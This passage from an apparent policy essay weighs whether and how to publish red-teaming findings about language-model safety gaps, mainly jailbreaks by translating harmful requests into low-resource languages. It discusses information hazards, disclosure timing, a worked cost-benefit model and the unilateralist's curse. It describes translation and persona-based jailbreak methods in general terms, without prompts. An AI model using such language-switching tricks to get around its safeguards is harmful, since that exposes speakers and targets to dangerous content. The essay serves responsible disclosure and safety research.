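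An attacker who wants a single answer needs only one request in one language, which costs 50 cents to translate at the same rates, or nothing with machine translation. Withholding a large set of careful translations therefore hinders researchers far more than it hinders that attacker. The argument is weaker when the team has selected the requests because they work, since an attacker would then have to repeat the search as well as the translation.

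### Keeping the whole test private

Gray Swan publishes results for each model it tests but keeps the items in its 17 benchmarks private. Its stated reason, unlike those above, is that the items would no longer be a fair test if they ended up in training data.

The Amazon study offers some evidence that this happens. Singhania and colleagues started some conversations with public requests from Deng and colleagues and others with unpublished requests written by their own testers. The models refused 49% of the public requests and 12% of the unpublished ones. The team suggests that developers may have tuned their models on the public set. It also notes that the public requests are blunt questions, which recent models tend to refuse anyway, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training.

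When a test is private, readers have to trust the tester. Outsiders can't check it for mistranslations like the six that Zhang and colleagues found, and native speakers can't point out requests that make no sense in their language. This is less of a problem for Gray Swan's current work, since none of its nine risk areas is about language. It would become a serious problem if a company used the same approach to certify a model's safety in Hausa.

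In February 2026, by contrast, MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, called for attack code that others can audit and use to regenerate the same test. It complained that organisations currently test with different informal collections of attacks, so they struggle to justify their claims to auditors and regulators. The announcement doesn't discuss what attackers might do with such code.

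An auditor can examine code that the public can't see, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A tester could show the full test to a few independent reviewers, including native speakers, and publish their findings. For language studies, the reviewers would need the translated text as well as the code, because online translation services change and the same program may produce different requests a year later.

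Public bodies sometimes release their test material too. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, developed with a local university. It has more than 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The team released the examples, the human-checked translations and the evaluation code. They built the set from unsafe material already on the web, so releasing it probably helped attackers less than a list of successful jailbreaks would have.

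### Access on request

The simplest option between full release and secrecy is to share material on request. This keeps the material away from casual misusers and gives the researchers a record of who has it. It works badly when the researchers change jobs, stop answering or have no clear rule for deciding who gets access.

Certification can exclude the people best placed to use the data. A radio journalist who broadcasts in Hausa or a volunteer who builds software for Yoruba speakers may have no university address and know no one who could vouch for them. A team could exclude fewer of these people by accepting community organisations, promising an answer within two weeks and leaving a copy of the data with an institution in a country where people speak the language. The copy would also keep the data available if the team lost interest.

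### Delayed release

Delaying release makes sense if a developer is using the time to fix a problem, but none of the nine papers describes a delay for that reason. Anyanwu and colleagues haven't released their data yet, so other researchers who want to test models in Yoruba must wait or translate their own requests.

Waiting to release data can also make exact replication impossible. The provider withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 while Akinode and colleagues were still running their experiments, so the team could report only partial results for both. If the team had held its data for another year, nobody could have checked those results on the same models.

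A team that delays releasing its data should name a release date when it publishes the paper. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Readers can then check that the data released later are the data the team used.

### A private subset

A team can publish most of its test requests and hold back the rest to check whether fixes work. But low-resource languages have few good test requests, and other researchers can't use the ones the team holds back.

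If a team keeps too few requests private, the check is useless. Suppose a team has 400 requests, and a later model gives harmful answers to 5% of the public ones and 15% of the private ones. If the team kept 100 private, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it kept only 20 private, 15% is three harmful answers, and chance alone would produce at least three about 9% of the time. Several teams working in the same language could pool their private requests, but they would have to agree on who looks after them.

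### Redacted answers

When researchers publish a model's answers with the dangerous details removed, readers can see whether the model refused, went off topic or tried to help, but not whether the help was correct, which is often the most important question. Researchers can partly make up for this by having an expert score the full answers and publishing the scores.

Redaction also takes someone who knows both the subject and the language. An editor who relies on machine translation might remove a harmless sentence and leave in a quantity that makes the answer dangerous. For many low-resource languages, the few people who could do the redaction are already translating the requests and judging the answers.

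Redacting answers also deprives researchers who work in the language of the complete answers they need to train a better AI judge for it. A team can meet much of that need by redacting only the answers that contain dangerous instructions. Answers that repeat a stereotype or misunderstand the question are almost useless to an attacker, and they made up many of the models' errors in the Nigerian study.

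## How can benefit and misuse be weighed in one decision?

A team can compare the extra harm that publication would make possible with the harm it would prevent. Most of the numbers are guesses, but the comparison is still useful because it shows which guess the decision depends on. For a severe weakness, that guess may not be how much damage an attacker could do, even though people argue about that most.

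### When true information is dangerous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. It distinguishes several kinds. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details. An attention hazard arises because someone who wants to do harm has countless options, and discussing one shows them where to look, even if it was already public.

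A red-teaming paper can contain data, idea and attention hazards. A polished test request or a complete harmful answer is a data hazard. Translating a request to avoid a refusal was an idea hazard in 2023, but most of the harm from revealing that idea has already happened. A news headline that names a language with weak safeguards creates an attention hazard even if the paper has been online for months, so prior publication is not a complete defence.

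Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a company demanded the removal of a paper about one language, more people would probably read the paper.

Bostrom's essay also gives reasons against secrecy. Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because information is so valuable and ignorance has dangers of its own. Secrecy policies have also often served special interests. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders use their access to secrets to advance their careers. The essay does not choose between restricting some kinds of research and committing firmly to free inquiry.

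### Who gains more from a published finding?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it adds to it. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, if it gets more people working on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

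Publishing a plain translation attack gives few people an ability they lacked, since someone who can use a translation tool could also think of trying another language. Publishing a set of requests that native speakers have refined to get past a filter gives that ability to far more people, because many could paste the requests in but few could write them.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws usually works well because patches are quick, complete and easy to spread. They contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. AI misuse is often closer to the lock case than to software flaws. For example, criminals who clone a chief executive's voice exploit people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a patch can't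 fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication does more to help misuse than to prevent it.

A language gap is harder to repair than a software flaw but easier than a flaw in a lock. If the model is closed, meaning people can use it only through its developer's service, the developer can repair it for everyone, though less quickly and completely than a patch repairs software. An open-weight model is closer to the lock, because its developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

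Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to researchers who had used arguments from software security to justify releasing text-generating models in 2019. Those researchers argued that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that "security through obscurity" doesn't work. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) repeats the point about obscurity to defend publishing attacks on customer-service agents, but promises the working details only to trusted parties. Secrecy is no substitute for a repair, but publishing the details doesn't necessarily lead to one.

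Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every team could excuse itself by saying that another team would soon have published the same thing. That popular defence carries no weight in this framework. By that standard, none of the three teams that reported language gaps in October 2023 could justify publishing solely by pointing to the other two.

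Even the software model may be weakening. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give three conditions under which telling the vendor first protects people:

- attackers don't yet know about the flaw
- the vendor can patch it before someone else rediscovers it
- users can install the patch before attackers work out from it how to exploit the flaw

They argue that AI is undermining all three. The second condition was doubtful from the start for a language gap, because trying another language is much quicker than retraining a model.

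### A simple model

Suppose a team is choosing between publishing everything at once and telling only the developer. The cost of publishing is

added misuse = likely attackers × share who would not have found the weakness anyway × uplift × time until repair

Uplift here means the extra harm that an average attacker does each month with the model's help. On the other side is

benefit = harm avoided through earlier repair + harm avoided by better-informed users

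Repairing a weakness earlier protects ordinary users and also stops attackers who would have found it without the paper. The cases below use invented numbers and measure both benefit and misuse by how many people are seriously hurt.

| | Everyday harm, closed model | Severe threat, closed model | Severe threat, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Share who would not have found it anyway | 50% | 80% | 80% |
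| Uplift (people hurt per attacker per month) | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Months until repair after publication | 6 | 1 | No repair, in use for 24 |
| Added misuse | 3 | 16 | 384 |
| Benefit | 15.9 | 4 | 120 |
| Publish everything at once? | Yes | No, tell the developer first | No |

#### Everyday harm in a closed model

A chatbot often gives unsafe answers about medicines and self-harm in one low-resource language, and these answers seriously hurt four users each month. It will also write threats in that language, and 50 people might use them to harass others. The added misuse is 50 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 6 = 3.

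Publication brings the repair forward from nine months to six. Each month saved spares the four users who would otherwise be harmed, plus an average of half a victim of the harassers who would have found the weakness anyway, so saving three months spares 13.5 people. Warnings also let users avoid a tenth of the first kind of harm during the six months before the repair, which spares another 2.4 people.

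Uplift would have to be almost ten times higher to reverse the decision. The timing of the repair matters far more. If publication brought the repair forward by less than about four days, the added misuse would outweigh the benefit, and there is little evidence that publication speeds up repairs at all.

#### A severe threat in a closed model

In this example, the same kind of gap lets people get help with a weapon. An uplift of 1 could mean that each attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of carrying out an attack that hurts 10,000 people. The developer would repair the gap one month after publication or two months after a private report.

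Publishing at once adds 20 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 16 to the harm from misuse. But it also stops four attackers, who would have found the gap anyway, one month sooner. The team should therefore tell the developer and publish after the repair.

In this case, the number of attackers and the uplift don't affect which choice is better, because they multiply both the added misuse and the benefit. If the weapon were ten times worse, the added misuse would be 160 and the benefit 40. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise note that greater potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure, whether good or bad.

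The decision reverses if the developer would take more than five months to fix the gap after a private report. Publishing at once would then do less harm, because four attackers would otherwise keep using the gap for more than four extra months. A publication deadline limits that risk.

A safety gap that lets attackers get hacking help from a closed model may lose much of its value to them within a year, even if no one repairs it. *SoK* (2026), which assesses AI's abilities in software vulnerability research, found that open-weight models tend to match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. This may not hold for biology.

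#### The same threat in an open-weight model

If the model is open-weight and stays in use for 24 months, the added misuse is 20 × 0.8 × 1 × 24 = 384. Publication can still help somewhat, because companies that host copies of the model can add filters. If those filters stop a quarter of all 20 attackers, the misuse prevented is 20 × 0.25 × 1 × 24 = 120.

The decision reverses if fewer than 25% of the attackers needed the paper. That is quite possible, because someone with their own copy of the model may be able to remove its safeguards altogether and would then have no use for a language gap. If only 10% needed the paper, the added misuse would fall to 48, well below the benefit. If the team knew which companies were the main hosts, it could also warn them privately and get much of the benefit without the publicity.

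### How well does anyone know these numbers?

Nobody has measured what share of attackers would have missed a particular language gap on their own. Uplift, the extra help an attacker gets from the model, is hardly better known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or who publish their results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or weapons treaties. They often test harmless procedures instead, and governments classify much of the relevant data.

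Software security has the same problem. *SoK* cites two firms that disagree about whether attackers are getting faster. Mandiant reports that the time to exploit a flaw has turned negative, meaning that attacks tend to come first, while VulnCheck finds no change in the share of flaws that attackers exploit on or before the day of disclosure.

The problem remains in a more elaborate model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compared four ways of releasing a dual-use AI model, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions. Releasing a model is a different decision from publishing a finding, but it has a similar structure. Withholding delays only people who have no other route to the same capability. In the paper's baseline, capable attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43, so withholding delays defenders longer.

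Even if a red-teaming result is not published, an attacker may still find a language in which a chatbot's safeguards fail by trying one language after another. A clinic choosing a chatbot will probably never run its own red-team test, so without a published result it may not learn of the gap.

Each of Commey's four policies was best under some assumptions, and how often depended heavily on the ranges chosen for 13 uncertain inputs. A team shouldn't expect its own calculations to settle the decision either, but it can use them to decide what to find out next. In the severe closed-model case, the most useful step would be to ask the developer how long a repair will take.

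### When several teams find the same gap

So far the model has assumed one team. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined what happens when several people can each take the same step alone. Suppose five teams find the same severe gap, publication would do more harm than good, and each team has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

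1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

The most optimistic team decides for all the others, even if no team is selfish or careless. The risk grows with the number of teams.

Consultation helps because one team's error no longer decides the outcome. If the five teams, each with a 20% chance of error, followed a majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong for the decision to be wrong. The chance of that is about 6% if their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty AI judge, they would be wrong together 20% of the time, and voting would not help. A team therefore gains more from asking a weapons expert or a native speaker than from asking another team that used the same method.

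Sometimes the teams can't talk, because they don't know about each other or because they disagree about whether to share the finding at all. They can still correct for the curse by requiring stronger evidence before they act. In one of the paper's examples, two agents should act only if the apparent benefit exceeds about half the typical error in their estimates, and four should act only if it exceeds the full typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply, makes a similar point and objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents, even those who allow for their own mistakes.

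A team can also consult others without revealing much, by describing the kind of harm and the quality of the answers but leaving out the language and the requests.

### The cost of a rule of silence

Letting any one team veto publication can suppress useful findings. Suppose publication would do good, and each of the five teams independently has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. A single-team veto would block publication 67% of the time, compared with about 6% under a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and under the principle they propose, people should not block things on their own judgement either. A developer that can stop publication through a non-disclosure agreement has such a veto and an interest in using it.

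*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people who acted alone have usually done good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. The essay argues that because people already face strong pressure to conform, anyone who wants inaction should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule. Several commenters replied that this record is a poor guide to technologies with irreversible effects.

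Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical case for acting without the group's agreement. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported the leak.

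Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little damage, because years of testing follow. The curse matters most where such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. On that view, a team with a finding about a severe threat should consult widely before publishing, while a team that has found that a model gives bad advice about medicines has less reason to wait for everyone's agreement.

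### Full, staged and restricted disclosure

Full disclosure makes most sense when attackers can easily find the weakness themselves and many other people could use the warning. Yong and colleagues took this position after notifying OpenAI. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of a persona-based jailbreak, names the jailbreak and its creator. It argues that jailbreaks already circulate freely among enthusiasts but few people outside those groups study them, so publication was more likely to help security researchers. This reasoning applies Commey's point about who gets delayed.

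The same premise can support partial disclosure. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that well-known ways of framing a request jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The author did not notify the companies because the general weakness was already public, but still withheld the exact prompts. This approach assumes that the prompts are hazardous to publish but the general method is not. Advance notice might still have helped the companies.

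Staged disclosure is most useful when the developer can fix a flaw but may not do so without pressure. Transluce generally follows it for severe flaws. Landolt and colleagues cite an economic argument by Arora and others that the best disclosure deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make it start. They also cite Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software. If publicity does little to speed up repairs, staged disclosure loses much of its advantage over a private report.

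Restricted disclosure makes most sense when the harm could be catastrophic or nobody can repair the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* takes this approach to eight open-weight models. MLCommons treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm. It published an overall grade for each model and a pooled result for each type of harm, but restricted the attack prompts and code to authorised reviewers. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled result.

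After consulting child-safety experts, MLCommons now expects to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation, which the experts advised would help the organisations that respond to it. A member organisation said such sensitive results should appear only with margins of error. The benchmark can't yet provide adequate ones, so MLCommons withheld the breakdown by model for every type of harm. The same requirement would rule out many published tables of success rates by language.

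*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports support at an expert workshop for a similar division, in which the public gets general insights and trusted bodies get the details. The label "information hazard" could become an excuse for hiding embarrassing results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that a named committee, including an independent reviewer, sign each decision to withhold material. The committee would state who could misuse the material and how, consider milder measures such as redaction, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Anyone could appeal to a new committee.

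Navaie also wants a public log of what researchers are withholding. That would suit most language studies, though the log entry for a severe gap should wait until the gap is fixed.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Much of the dispute is about facts. Supporters of full disclosure expect attackers to find a weakness quickly even if it isn't published, while supporters of restriction expect published details to save attackers effort. People also disagree about whether developers act on private reports. Developers could help settle that by publishing when they received each report and when they repaired the flaw.

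Better evidence wouldn't settle how much weight to give a small chance of disaster. In the severe cases above, a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting 10,000 people counts the same as one certain injury. MLCommons gives the disaster more weight because it judges each disclosure by its worst realistic harm. Someone equally cautious about withholding results could reply that an injury to a user who was never warned is also irreversible.

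The other disagreement is about whose harm counts. Yong and colleagues wrote that low-resource languages have about 1.2 billion speakers, and treated weak safeguards for those speakers as a harm separate from misuse by outsiders. Shevlane and Dafoe's main framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves accidental harm to an appendix. That limit was reasonable for their question, but a team that copied it would leave out most of the harm a language gap causes.

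In the everyday-harm case, leaving out the injured users reverses the decision. The added misuse is still 3, but the benefit falls from 15.9 to 1.5, because the only remaining benefit is stopping some harassers sooner. A review that considered only security would therefore recommend against publishing, even though four people a month were coming to serious harm.

Counting speakers' injuries equally doesn't settle whether speakers should have a say. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where three agents could take an action and two of them favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. They suggest that a vote among only the three agents might be the wrong vote to hold. When there is a safety gap in a language, the people able to publish it are mostly researchers, who are most likely to consult developers and security experts. Speakers of the language can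 tell them things those experts can't, such as whether people already rely on the chatbot for medical advice and whether they have anything safer to use.
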